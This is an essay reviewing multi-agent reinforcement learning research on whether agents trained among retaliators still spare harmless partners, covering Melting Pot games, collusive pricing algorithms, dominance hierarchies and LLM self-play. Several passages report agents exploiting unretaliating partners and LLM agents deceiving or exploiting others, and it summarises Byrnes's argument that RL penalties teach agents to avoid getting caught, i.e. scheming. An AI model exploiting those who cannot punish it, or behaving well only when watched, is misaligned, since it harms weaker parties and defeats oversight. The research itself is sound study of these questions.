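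The selfish agents probably had little restraint to begin with. When they played among themselves, they earned about 7 each, while the prosocial agents earned 19 to 23, so the selfish agents seem to have mostly defected on one another. Each algorithm also had only one training run in this game, so another run might have gone differently.

In Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues report that some agents in the version of Territory with separate rooms claimed less than an agent that moved and painted at random, even though every other player was inert and the whole map was available to claim. This result is not evidence of restraint, because the agents had trained among active neighbours and their policies probably failed in such an unfamiliar setting.

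A second scenario from Agapiou and colleagues, in which only one player is inert, helps diagnose this. If agents do well there but badly when every player is inert, they probably failed to respond to the opportunity.

### When exploitation counts as success

Melting Pot's main score goes up when an agent exploits a harmless partner. The partner's losses lower the score only in games where they also reduce the agent's own reward, as they do for the parent in Daycare. In one of the 2021 scenarios, two unconditional cooperators join six focal agents. Leibo and colleagues write that the focal agents will do well by defecting against the two cooperators, provided they can recognise them and don't defect on one another by mistake.

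The score also penalises agents that never retaliate. In version 2.0, some bots in the Prisoner's Dilemma defect until their partner defects back and then switch to tit-for-tat. An agent that always cooperated would earn nothing from them. In some games in the 2021 tests, defectors could exploit prosocial agents that had learned only to cooperate with one another.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) also count a higher reward as better adaptation. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, they trained an agent that adjusts its policy to the behaviour of the players around it. In a Chicken scenario it earned 34, compared with 20 to 27 for three other methods. They attribute this lead to the agent's ability to cooperate or betray depending on what the others do, and say that the other methods tended towards mutual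 cooperation. Their comparison covers only the learner's reward, so it doesn't show how much of the lead came at the other players' expense.

Agapiou and colleagues recognise that the main score leaves out how the background players fare. They propose those players' average return as a secondary measure, because an agent's effect on them may indicate how it would affect people. It could reveal what they call "side effects", where the focal agents do well and everyone else is worse off as a result. They also suggest measuring how evenly the harm or benefit is distributed. But their published results for version 2.0 include only focal returns, plotted for each scenario and averaged for each substrate.

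Leibo and colleagues published the bots' returns for the 2021 version in rescaled form. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents than with selfish ones. The difference was especially large in Chicken, where the bots' returns were also slightly less equal with prosocial agents, probably because not every bot found one to exploit. The figures are for whole substrates, so they don't separate harmless bots from those that retaliate.

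Even separate figures would need careful reading, because a partner's return can fall for several reasons. Two of the reciprocators in Coins punish a thief by going for its coins first, and this retaliation accounts for part of the fall in their own returns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator's return can fall because green tokens have run out. To measure harm, we need to compare the partner's return with what it would have been if the agent had held back.

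### Switching retaliation on and off

A sound test would change the partner's response to harm and nothing else. Coins is a good game for this, since the harsh reciprocator would be a pure cooperator without its rule for punishing theft. The test could go like this:

1. Train agents with the harsh reciprocator until they mostly leave its coins alone.
2. Make a harmless version of the bot by deleting the rule that responds to theft. Keep the same network, so that it moves and collects coins just as before.
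3. Stop the agents from learning, and have each of them play both versions from the same starting positions, with the same sequence of coins.
4. At the start of each game, take control of the agent and make it steal one coin. Then wait 100 steps, so that any punishment is over.
5. After that, count how many of the partner's coins the agent could have reached first, and how many it took. Count only while the bot is cooperating.

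The forced theft is necessary because the two versions behave identically until somebody steals. An agent that never stole would never learn that one of them wouldn't retaliate, so it would treat both the same, and we might wrongly conclude that its restraint didn't depend on retaliation. Garbus and Pollack's method of taking over an agent to make it cheat would work here too.

The last step leaves out periods when the bot is punishing the agent. In those periods the bot takes coins of both colours, and the best response to a defector is to steal as well, so the agent's thefts could be a reaction to the punishment. Counting thefts as a share of the agent's opportunities adjusts for the retaliating bot spending less time cooperating.

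Each stolen coin leaves the partner 3 worse off, because it receives a penalty of 2 and misses the reward of 1 it would have earned by collecting the coin itself.

Three other differences between partners could distort the result. One is whether the partner keeps playing. A bot that stands still doesn't compete for coins, so an agent may take more of them only because they stay on the map longer. The harmless version should therefore play normally, with an inert bot as a separate comparison.

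An agent may also steal from a new bot because the agent's policy works badly with unfamiliar partners, whether or not they would retaliate. To check for this, the researchers could add bots from a separate training run, again with retaliation switched on and off.

The third is aiming skill, which matters in games with a beam. Agapiou and colleagues say the zapping bots in the open orchard are experienced at dodging. A partner that dodges less is easier to hit, so agents might hit it more often without being more willing to attack. Both versions of the bot should dodge equally well, and researchers should count shots as well as hits. They could also measure each agent's aim separately, on moving targets that give a reward and belong to nobody.

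The following invented numbers show how the comparisons would work in Coins. They give one agent's thefts per 100 opportunities.

| Partner | Coins stolen | Partner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, retaliates | 5 | 15 |
| Familiar, never retaliates | 55 | 165 |
| Unfamiliar, retaliates | 15 | 45 |
| Unfamiliar, never retaliates | 65 | 195 |
| Unfamiliar and inert | 75 | 150 |

Switching off retaliation raises the partner bot's loss by 150, whether the bot is familiar or not. Unfamiliarity adds 30, whether or not the bot retaliates. If the researchers had compared only the familiar bot that retaliates with the unfamiliar bot that doesn't, they would have found a difference of 180 and attributed all of it to retaliation.

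The agent steals most often from the inert bot, but that bot loses less than the unfamiliar harmless one. The inert bot would never have collected the coins itself, so it loses only 2 per theft. It would be best to report both the number of thefts and the partner's loss, since the two can rank partners differently.

The agent in the table holds back mainly because of retaliation. An agent that took 5 coins from both familiar bots would show restraint that didn't depend on retaliation during the test, though it might spare the harmless one out of habit or for other reasons. An agent that took 55 from both would show little restraint of any kind, and Melting Pot's baseline agents would probably do this in Coins.

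Researchers would need to repeat the test with many separately trained agents. Thousands of games with one agent would give a precise estimate for that agent but little information about how agents trained the same way usually behave.

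## What happens to weaker parties and bystanders?

Melting Pot's pacifists could have fired their beam, and its unconditional cooperators could have defected, but other parties cannot retaliate, either because they have no means of hurting an agent or because they are not players at all, like the customers of two shops that both raise their prices. An agent that maximises its own return has a reason to treat such a party well only if the rules link the agent's reward to what happens to that party, or if somebody else punishes the agent on the party's behalf.

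### A child that can't reach the fruit

In Daycare, one of the Melting Pot games, Agapiou and colleagues pair a parent with a child. Two kinds of fruit grow on trees and shrubs. The parent can pick from either and gets the same reward from any fruit. The child can pick only from shrubs, can't tell shrubs from trees, and can eat only one kind of fruit. The parent can't see which kind, so the child has to show the parent, for example by repeatedly trying to pick a fruit it can't reach.

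The child has no weapon and nothing to trade. But if it eats nothing for 200 steps, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, and during that time the parent gets no reward from eating. Both players can always see how long ago the child last ate.

For the parent, the tantrum works like retaliation, although the child doesn't choose it. Suppose the child never finds fruit by itself, and the parent gathers at a steady rate whenever it isn't helping. A parent that ignores the child earns reward in only 200 of every 300 steps, so it loses a third of its possible reward. A parent that spends h of every 200 steps feeding the child loses h/200 of it. In the long run, helping is better if h is below about 67. For a parent with γ = 0.99 that always helps at the last moment, the limit is about 45, because the effort comes before the reward it saves.

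This incentive also limits how much help the child gets. One fruit every 200 steps prevents a tantrum, and the parent gains almost nothing by providing a second in that time. Agapiou and colleagues advise a parent whose child mostly looks after itself to help only when necessary, such as when a tantrum is close.

Now suppose a hungry child still left the game for 100 steps, but the parent could keep eating. The child would be as badly off as before, but the parent's best response would be never to help. The parent might even do better with the child away, since the child would no longer be taking fruit from the shrubs.

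Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) reported the trained agent's average return in Daycare with the tantrum rule in place. Their paper describes *marl-jax*, a software package for training agents and testing them with unfamiliar partners.

| Trained agent | Bot it played with | Actor-critic | OPRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | Parent that picks whatever fruit the child tries for | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Child | Parent that never helps | 0.22 | 0.00 |
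| Parent | Child that keeps trying for the fruit it wants | 109 | 126 |
| Parent | Child that mostly looks after itself | 155 | 171 |

The trained children earned almost no return even with a helpful parent, so their low returns don't show that parents neglected them. The trained parents earned 26 to 29 percent less with the child that needed more help. This drop doesn't show whether they helped, because time spent helping and time lost to tantrums both reduce the parent's return. The child's return would show whether they did, but Mehta and colleagues report only the trained agent's return.

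*CoDreamer* (2024) describes agents trained in Daycare on the sum of both players' rewards. That reward would give the parent a reason to feed the child even without tantrums, as long as the child's meal was worth more than the fruit the parent could have eaten in the same time.

### Two sellers and their customers

The weaker party in Daycare is a player, but research on pricing algorithms represents customers only as a formula. Those customers are worse off because the sellers hold back from competing with each other.

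Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each an independent Q-learner. In every period, both sellers chose one of 15 prices at the same time. Each remembered only the previous pair of prices, which gave it 225 situations to learn about. A unit cost 1 to make, and the first seller's sales were

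q₁ = e^(4(2−p₁)) / (e^(4(2−p₁)) + e^(4(2−p₂)) + 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents the option of buying neither product. The seller's reward was its profit, (p₁ − 1)q₁, and the discount factor was 0.95. The sellers chose prices at random to begin with and explored less and less over time. Each of the 1,000 sessions ran until neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods.

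At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither seller could raise its profit for that period by changing its price alone. The sellers' joint profit is highest at the monopoly price, about 1.93. Calvano and colleagues measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. On average, they had risen 85 percent of the way, and the figure stayed between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of settings for learning and exploration. It fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

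When both sellers settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. We can use the demand formula to calculate the effect of this price on customers. The last row uses the standard measure of how much buyers benefit from being able to buy at these prices. Here, that measure equals a quarter of the natural logarithm of the denominator above.

| Per period | Competitive price (1.47) | Common learned price (1.78) | Monopoly price (1.93) |
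|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of each seller | 0.223 | 0.323 | 0.337 |
| Buyers' surplus | 0.715 | 0.440 | 0.327 |

At the learned price, the two sellers together gain 0.20 per period and the buyers lose 0.27. The buyers can respond only by buying less. This gives them a little leverage, because it would keep even a monopolist from charging more than 1.93, but not enough to bring the price back down to the competitive level.

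To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The rival then cut its own price from 1.78 to about 1.54. Both sellers then raised their prices gradually, and in most cases they returned to their original prices after five to seven periods. The price war made the initial cut unprofitable in over 95 percent of cases and typically reduced the undercutting seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent.

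The threat of a price war protects each seller from being undercut by the other, but it deprives buyers of the price cuts that the sellers would otherwise have made.

### Does punishment really keep the prices up?

Sellers may keep prices high because they never discovered that undercutting is profitable, so high prices alone aren't evidence that a threat is restraining them. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices even among Q-learners that maximized only current-period profit or had no memory of past prices, so punishment couldn't have been the reason. According to *Learning to Charge More* (2025), Abada and Lambin attributed such prices to poor exploration.

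Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied that it depends on how the sellers explore. They call collusion "genuine" if reward and punishment sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. The sellers that Asker and his co-authors studied started by greatly overestimating what every price would earn. Each price they tried earned less than expected, so they kept switching until their estimates matched their earnings. Such sellers can stop exploring before they learn that undercutting is profitable.

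Calvano and colleagues compared inflated starting estimates with random exploration in a market where the two products were identical, each unit cost sellers 1 and customers would pay up to 2. With random exploration, sellers without memory charged about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Sellers with memory also priced competitively if their discount factor was low, but those with a high discount factor earned over 80 percent of monopoly profits. With inflated starting estimates, prices were high even when sellers had no memory or gave future profits almost no weight.

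This is good evidence that retaliation matters under random exploration. A seller without memory can still charge a high price, but it can't respond to a price cut. When neither seller could respond, neither held back from cutting prices, and the buyers were better off.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the original market, stopped them from learning, and examined the resulting policies. The price wars still occurred, and a one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. But the rival usually responded the same way when the researchers forced a seller to raise its price, as Epivent and Lambin had already observed. In 914 of the pairs, the two policies led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. A return to high prices after a cut is therefore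 weak evidence that the cut was the reason for the price war.

Neither observation rules out punishment. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that 92 percent of their sessions returned to the long-run prices from any starting point, which they took as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. In their reply, they pointed out that grim trigger also punishes price rises, though they found it puzzling that sellers would learn this by trial and error.

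A more serious problem for the punishment account is that undercutting was profitable if a seller did it well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated each seller's best response to its partner's fixed policy. This best response, which could involve a series of price changes, earned 17.5 percent more on average than the seller's own policy. Both sellers were already playing a best response in only one of the 1,024 pairs.

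The 2020 results look very different. In about half of those sessions, both sellers were playing a best response at the prices they reached, and the average loss from not doing so was 0.2 percent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation let a seller change its price only once before returning to its learned policy. But Calvano and colleagues describe the calculation as a comparison with best responses, so this may not explain the discrepancy. Training accounts for some of the discrepancy, because the available gain was 10.4 percent in five pairs trained until their policies were stable, as in the original study.

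Punishment and poor exploration could both keep the same sellers from undercutting. Price wars during training may have taught them that a simple price cut is unprofitable, and their exploration may have faded before they found a better way to undercut. If so, the threat of retaliation restrains these sellers but wouldn't restrain one that had learned to play a best response.

The sellers' restraint also depended on whom they faced. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, they averaged 0.67 with their training partners and 0.13 with sellers from other training runs. They averaged 0.22 with a scripted rival that always charged the monopoly price and never retaliated. When they faced a grim-trigger seller, which cooperated at first but retaliated if undercut, 77 percent of them undercut it within four periods and set off a permanent price war. Because the sellers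 treated unfamiliar rivals much the same whether or not those rivals retaliated, these tests can't show how removing retaliation alone would affect restraint.

Other recent work doesn't settle the matter either. *Learning to Charge More* treats incomplete learning as one of three routes to high prices. The other two involve punishment and reward. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) studies an algorithm that uses win-stay, lose-shift (also known as Pavlov) and punishes price cuts enough to make them unprofitable in that market. Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, analyses what happens when the sellers' owners choose how much their algorithms explore. In a version revised in August 2026, he shows that every equilibrium leaves both owners with more than the competitive payoff. In his simulations, the owners tend to choose more exploration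 than is best for them jointly, so high prices needn't come from too little exploration.

Buyers lose the same amount whatever keeps prices high, but a regulator's options depend on the cause. If the sellers avoid undercutting each other because they have learned that it starts a price war, hiding their prices from each other should help. Separating the sellers should help, at least for a while, if they are only repeating a pattern they happened to learn together. When Calvano and colleagues gave their trained sellers new partners and let them keep learning, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent and then partly recovered.

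### Weaker sellers and low-ranking agents

A weaker party can do well if it can still threaten to retaliate. Calvano and colleagues also trained pairs of sellers with unequal costs. When a unit cost one seller 1 and the other 0.25, the average profit gain was still 71 percent. The weaker seller gained proportionally more, with a profit that was a higher multiple of what it would have earned under competition, 1.44 times the stronger seller's multiple. It may have done so well because it could still start a price war, but the experiment didn't test this.

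An agent that can retaliate as strongly as the others may still be treated badly. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024) trained 300 separate populations of six agents to play Chicken in random pairs. If both agents played dove, each got 0, and if both played hawk, each got −10. If only one played hawk, it got 5 and the other got −2. Each agent saw only its opponent's identity, so it could respond to that opponent's past behaviour only through what it had learned.

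All the agents started with the same abilities, but they learned a pecking order. In each pair, one agent usually played hawk and the other gave way. In most of the orders, each agent dominated all those ranked below it. Each agent's rank was arbitrary, with 248 different orders across the 300 populations.

An agent that dominates k of the five others earns an average of (5k − 2(5 − k))/5 per game. This is 5 for the agent at the top and −2 for the agent at the bottom, whereas every agent would earn 0 if they all played dove. The agent at the bottom could retaliate at any time, but against a hawk it would earn 8 less than by giving way, and it would benefit only if the hawk learned to back down. The agent at the top would give up 5 per game by playing dove and isn't punished for playing hawk, so the threat of punishment restrains only the subordinate.

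The order depended on agents recognising one another, and it weakened as the researchers added errors to the agents' observations of their opponents' identities. It could also outlast the agents that first learned it. When Rachum and colleagues put two trained agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers typically settled 80 percent of the relationships among themselves the same way as the original population, compared with about half expected by chance.

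These agents became weak through learning, so the experiment doesn't show how a strong agent treats one that was weak from the start. Few experiments seem to test this with agents that learn from the game's own rewards. The closest is the version of the orchard in which only one of the twelve agents had a working beam. Demir and colleagues define an asymmetric social dilemma by differences in the rewards agents receive for the same outcomes, not by differences in their ability to punish. Rachum and colleagues mention a version of Chicken for players of unequal ability, but the experiments they cite used human players.

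Researchers have varied power more directly in experiments with language models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes groups of these models sharing a limited resource. Adding a dominant agent lowered the measures of cooperation by up to 87 percent, and dominant agents usually overused the resource far more than their subordinates did. One exception was Gemini-3.1-Flash, which was fairly restrained in the role of king. The models' behaviour came from earlier training rather than the game's rewards, so these results are weaker evidence of how restraint is learned.

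An agent can also be weaker because of what it knows or believes. In one of the games in *When Agents Lie* (2026), a single Llama agent among four GPT agents earned 0.82 on average while the others earned 2.37, and among Claude agents it earned 0.02 while they earned 2.62. The study attributes this to Llama's trust in the other agents' announced plans. The gaps were much smaller in the other games. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a similar problem in bargaining between a supplier and a purchaser, where the supplier began to exploit the purchaser once it could see the most the purchaser could pay.

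## Does restraint learned under threat extend to those who pose none?

An agent that has learned to leave retaliators alone may later meet a partner that never retaliates. If the agent maximises its own return and knows that the partner won't retaliate, it will exploit the partner. But trained agents seldom know this, and they may spare a harmless partner for reasons unrelated to the partner's welfare. An agent may be unable to tell the partner from a reciprocator. It may never have tried harming such a partner, and so never have learned that the partner won't retaliate. Or training among retaliators may have given it a general habit of restraint that persists without any threat. How long a harmless partner stays safe depends on which explanation is right.

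### Harmless partners in a crowd of reciprocators

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an unconditional cooperator and a reciprocator behave identically until somebody defects, so an agent with a new partner can only judge the partner's type from how common each type is. As in the earlier examples, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, and defecting on a cooperator gives the defector 5 and the cooperator 0. Suppose a share p of the partners cooperate unconditionally and the rest play grim trigger, defecting forever once the agent has defected on them.

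Waiting doesn't help the agent here, because a partner's cooperation looks the same whichever type it is. And once the agent has defected, it does best to keep defecting against either type. It therefore has to choose between cooperating with everyone, for 3/(1−γ), and defecting on everyone, for an average of

p × 5/(1−γ) + (1−p) × (5 + γ/(1−γ)).

Defecting is better if

p > 1 − 1/(2γ),

which is about 44 percent at γ = 0.9. If harmless partners are rarer than that, a reward-maximising agent cooperates with everyone, and they are as safe as the retaliators. Biologists know a similar arrangement as Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species benefits from looking like one that predators have learned to avoid.

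Greater patience raises the share of harmless partners above which an agent does better to defect on everyone. That share never exceeds one half, because the agent gains 2 per round by exploiting a harmless partner and loses 2 per round when a grim partner punishes it.

Harmless partners are much less safe if the rest of the population plays tit-for-tat, because the agent can then test each partner while losing little reward. It defects in the first round and cooperates in the second. If the partner defects in the second round, the agent cooperates from then on. If the partner cooperates, this shows that the partner is harmless, and the agent defects in every later round.

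With an unconditional cooperator, this plan earns 5, then 3, then 5 in every round after that. At γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 18.2 higher than with steady cooperation. With tit-for-tat, the plan earns 5, then 0, then 3 in every round after that, and the total is 0.7 lower than with steady cooperation. If a share p of partners are harmless, testing raises the expected return when 18.2p > 0.7(1−p), which means p must be above about 3.7 percent. The table shows how large the harmless share must be before a reward-maximising agent stops cooperating with everyone.

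| The other partners play | γ = 0.7 | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 28.6% | 37.5% | 44.4% | 49.5% |
| Tit-for-tat | 1.9% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The general threshold for tit-for-tat is (3γ−2)(1−γ)/(γ(3−γ)). It peaks at about 4.6 percent, near γ = 0.82, so the test is worthwhile at any γ if one partner in twenty is harmless. A very patient agent has the most reason to run the test, because it lowers the agent's payoff by at most 1, while the reward for finding a harmless partner keeps growing with patience.

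The test does almost all of its damage to players that never retaliate. At γ = 0.9, it lowers an unconditional cooperator's return from 30 to 2.7. A tit-for-tat player's return falls only to 28.8, because the player recovers most of its loss when it retaliates.

Forgiveness has this effect only if it means ending a punishment early. Some of the grim partners that Agapiou and colleagues built overlook one defection. An agent that defects once against such a partner gains 2 points without being punished, but it can't tell whether the partner is harmless, because a harmless partner would respond the same way. To find out, the agent would have to defect again and risk permanent punishment, so the 44 percent threshold applies to the second defection.

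An agent that remembers only the last round can't carry out the test as described, because after a round of mutual cooperation it no longer knows that it has just tested the partner. It can instead keep defecting until the partner defects, then go back to cooperating. This loses more reward against tit-for-tat, and at γ = 0.9 it increases the agent's expected return only if at least about 10 percent of partners are harmless.

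An agent that sees another player cheat its partner learns whether the partner retaliates, without having to defect itself. The one-move record in Anastassacos and colleagues' experiment was too short to show this, but a longer one would reveal which players don't retaliate if it included how each had responded to defection.

### Harm that the agent never tried

The calculations assume that the agent knows some partners are harmless. An agent that has trained only with retaliators could not have learned this from experience.

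Consider a simple Q-learner with γ = 0.9 that has trained with grim-trigger partners. It has learned that cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Now it moves to partners that always cooperate and continues to learn, shifting its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. When it defects, it receives 5 and can still look forward to a future worth 30, for a total of 5 + 0.9 × 30 = 32. After n defections, its estimate of the value of defecting is

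32 − 18 × 0.9ⁿ,

which passes 30 at the twenty-first defection. If the agent tries defecting once in every hundred rounds, it will take about 2,100 rounds to discover that its new partners are worth exploiting. After that it will defect whenever it isn't experimenting.

An agent that had stopped experimenting would go on cooperating with harmless partners indefinitely, because it would never discover that they don't punish defection. An outsider could end this restraint by making the agent defect a few times and letting it learn from the results. The sellers in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's study may have passed up profitable price cuts for a similar reason.

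Methods that adjust a policy directly, such as PPO, have the same limitation because they learn from actions that the policy itself produces. If training with retaliators has pushed the probability of stealing from anyone down to one in a million, a few thousand games with harmless partners will probably include no thefts for the agent to learn from.

This kind of restraint is therefore safest for agents that pose no threat when the learner has stopped learning, or at least stopped exploring. Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners trained from scratch with an unconditional cooperator, so they were still exploring when they met it, and they learned to take its coins.

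### Can restraint become a lasting disposition?

Suppose an agent in Coins trains only with partners that punish theft. One policy it could learn is never to take another player's coins, even if it knows that the player will never respond. Another is to take coins from any player it can recognise as harmless. Both policies choose the same actions and earn the same reward with these training partners, so the reward does not favour either one.

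*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever in the agent led to the rewarded action, and that the agent need not come to pursue reward as a result. He expects that very capable trained agents won't be "reward optimizers", meaning agents that reliably prefer getting reward without completing their task to completing it without reward. In a note added in 2023, he limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, such as PPO.

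If Turner is right, an agent may hold back because training strengthened that behavior, without calculating what it would gain by harming others. But his argument doesn't specify exactly what training strengthens. It could be a tendency to leave other players' coins alone, or a tendency to check who is likely to retaliate.

Byrnes, who researches how to align agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning, expects restraint learned this way to be self-interested. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he calls it a misconception that an agent with a selfish reason to cooperate in 95 percent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. People find the idea natural, he argues, because their innate social drives make following norms rewarding in itself. An agent without such drives that sees someone queue for ice cream learns only that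 queueing leads to ice cream. By the same reasoning, an agent that is punished by a partner for theft learns only that theft leads to punishment, which gives it no reason to hold back where theft goes unpunished.

In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying and stealing looks the same to the learner as a penalty for getting caught lying and stealing. He expects the agent to learn to avoid getting caught. Retaliation is ambiguous in the same way, because a partner can punish only the harm it notices.

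The two positions are closer than they look. In the discussion below his essay, Byrnes says that reinforcement learning agents tend to want conspicuous things in the world that have come just before reward, and mostly don't want the reward itself. If a button on the wall delivers the reward, the agent will probably want someone to press the button, but it needn't want to short the wire behind it. Similarly, an agent that has often received reward after leaving its partners alone could value leaving them alone.

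The two positions mainly concern different kinds of agent. Byrnes is writing about agents that plan ahead, get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning, and never stop learning. He points out that for such agents, an untried action stops being unfamiliar as soon as they try it. For example, the Q-learner in the previous calculation shows restraint towards harmless partners only until it has tried exploiting them often enough. *Two notions of a goal*, an essay on what it means for a learning system to have a goal, makes a corresponding distinction between an agent whose training has ended, which only acts on what it has learned, and a continual learner, which keeps changing as it acts.

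Byrnes allows for exceptions, including cases where an agent deliberately avoids certain experiences. Many people refuse to try an addictive drug because they judge the choice by their current values, even though they would want more if they tried it. An agent that had come to value restraint could likewise avoid exploiting a harmless partner, and so never receive the reward that would change its values. But it would also have to avoid exploiting one by accident, which is difficult for an agent that learns by trying random actions.

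Experiments with smaller agents give some support to both accounts. In the rowing game, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues found that learners kept choosing partners by colour after colour had stopped predicting anything, which lowered their own rewards. This shows that learned behaviour can outlast the conditions that made it rewarding, at least in agents that have stopped learning. However, the learners were only choosing partners, and weren't giving up any gain from harming them.

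When learning continues, the evidence mostly favours Byrnes. In Cleanup, reciprocators had taught selfish agents to clean the river, but those agents soon cleaned less once they trained without the reciprocators. They had lost helpful partners as well as a threat, but any general disposition to clean they may have acquired was too weak to survive further training on their own reward.

Even without further learning, agents may not show restraint toward unfamiliar partners. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's sellers undercut unfamiliar rivals whether or not those rivals retaliated, which suggests that their learned restraint was specific to their training partners rather than a broad disposition.

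Whether restraint extends to harmless partners depends largely on the mix of partners in training. If every partner retaliates, an agent earns the same reward whether it shows restraint toward everyone or only toward those who retaliate. If some partners don't retaliate and the agent can identify them, selective restraint earns more, so reinforcement learning will tend to produce it. General restraint is therefore most likely to form when an agent has never trained with a harmless partner.

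### What language models do when their own reward is at stake

A language model starts reinforcement learning with habits picked up from human text. Byrnes largely exempts current language models from his argument for this reason, but says the exemption weakens as reinforcement learning contributes more to their behaviour. Language models are therefore a useful test of whether existing restraint survives training on an agent's own reward.

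Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families against copies of themselves. Each copy learned only from its own reward. For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the researchers called the actions A and B and left out the game's name, since the models had probably read about it. Every model initially earned more than it would have by always defecting, but drifted towards defection during training.

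The models also ended up greedy in two games about dividing goods, but most of them had not cooperated early on in those games. The Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low rewards and went straight to greedy play. In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players bid for coins, and each sees only its own rock-paper-scissors hand. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values each at 1, so they have to talk to find out who values the coins more. The trained models told each other the truth about their hands, and then each tried to take every coin.

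These results show that training a model on its own reward can remove its initial cooperation. But the copies the models trained with were becoming greedy too, so the results don't establish that the models were willing to harm partners only because those partners were harmless.

In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a smaller model, Gemma2-2b-it, on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either a tit-for-tat player or another language model. When the reward was the game's payoff, the model learned to defect. A patient agent would do better to cooperate with tit-for-tat, but the training seems to have scored each round separately. If so, the reward for a defection never included the loss from the partner's retaliation, and the model learned as if the discount factor γ were zero.

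Tennant and colleagues also trained the model with a penalty for defecting on a cooperator. The model then almost never defected on cooperators, and this restraint carried over to four other two-player, two-action games it hadn't trained on. This is good evidence that a language model can learn restraint in one game and apply it in others. But the researchers imposed the penalty whether or not the partner could respond, so the model learned restraint without any threat of retaliation.

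Models that had learned to exploit cooperators in the game also made similar choices when given an unrelated prompt. The results also depended on the order of the tokens that stood for the two actions. Some of what looked like a moral or selfish disposition may therefore have been a preference for a particular token. Tennant and colleagues plotted the model's behaviour with always-cooperating partners but gave no figures, so it is hard to say how much its treatment of them differed from its treatment of tit-for-tat.

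There is also some evidence of transfer outside games. *MoralReason* (2025) reports that rewarding language models for reasoning according to a chosen moral framework shifted their choices in unfamiliar scenarios for two of the three frameworks. These models also learned directly from a moral reward, so the result supports the idea that training can produce general dispositions but doesn't show that retaliation can.

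### From reciprocators to unconditional cooperators

A second set of agents from Piche and colleagues comes closer to the question, because these agents learned restraint among players that retaliate and then met players that don't. The researchers trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters using Advantage Alignment, a method of opponent shaping. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A¹. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

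A¹(t) + βγ A²(t) × Σ γ^(t−k) A¹(k),

where A² is the partner's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and the sum runs over earlier steps k. If the agent has recently done better than usual, the sum is positive, and training favours actions that help the partner. If it has done worse than usual, training favours actions that hurt the partner. The agent learns to reward and punish, and because its partner is learning the same way, each faces a partner that answers harm.

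The agent trained with its current self and earlier versions of itself as partners. None of these partners was designed to cooperate unconditionally, although the earliest versions could have been fairly forgiving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with each other and punished defectors. They also cooperated with a partner that always cooperated, even though they could have earned more by defecting.

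This is the clearest case so far of agents that trained among retaliators and then spared a harmless partner. But it fits all three explanations. An agent that never defects first can't discover that its partner is harmless, and rewards can't teach an agent to exploit its partner once it has stopped learning. To test whether the agents had a general disposition, the researchers would have had to make them defect and then observe what they did after seeing their partner keep cooperating.

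The agents behaved differently in the two games about dividing goods. In Split No-Comm, players bid for hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 to a player, and everyone can see the values. If the bids for an item add up to more than there is, the players share it in proportion to their bids. A cooperative player bids the maximum for items it values more than its partner does, nothing for those it values less, and half for those they value equally. A greedy player always bids the maximum. The table gives the average reward per round in both games. The figure for two cooperators in Split No-Comm follows from the rules, and Piche and colleagues measured the others.

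| First player and second player | Split No-Comm: first | Split No-Comm: second | Trust-and-Split: first | Trust-and-Split: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 | 127.5 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 | 102.7 | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Greedy and cooperator | 141.7 | 68.3 | 50.6 | 17.5 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 109.8 | 109.8 | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 | 82.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

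In Split No-Comm, the trained agents gained 6.5 over full cooperation, and their harmless partner lost 24.8, a little over two fifths of the loss a fully greedy player would have caused. Piche and colleagues call this partial exploitation.

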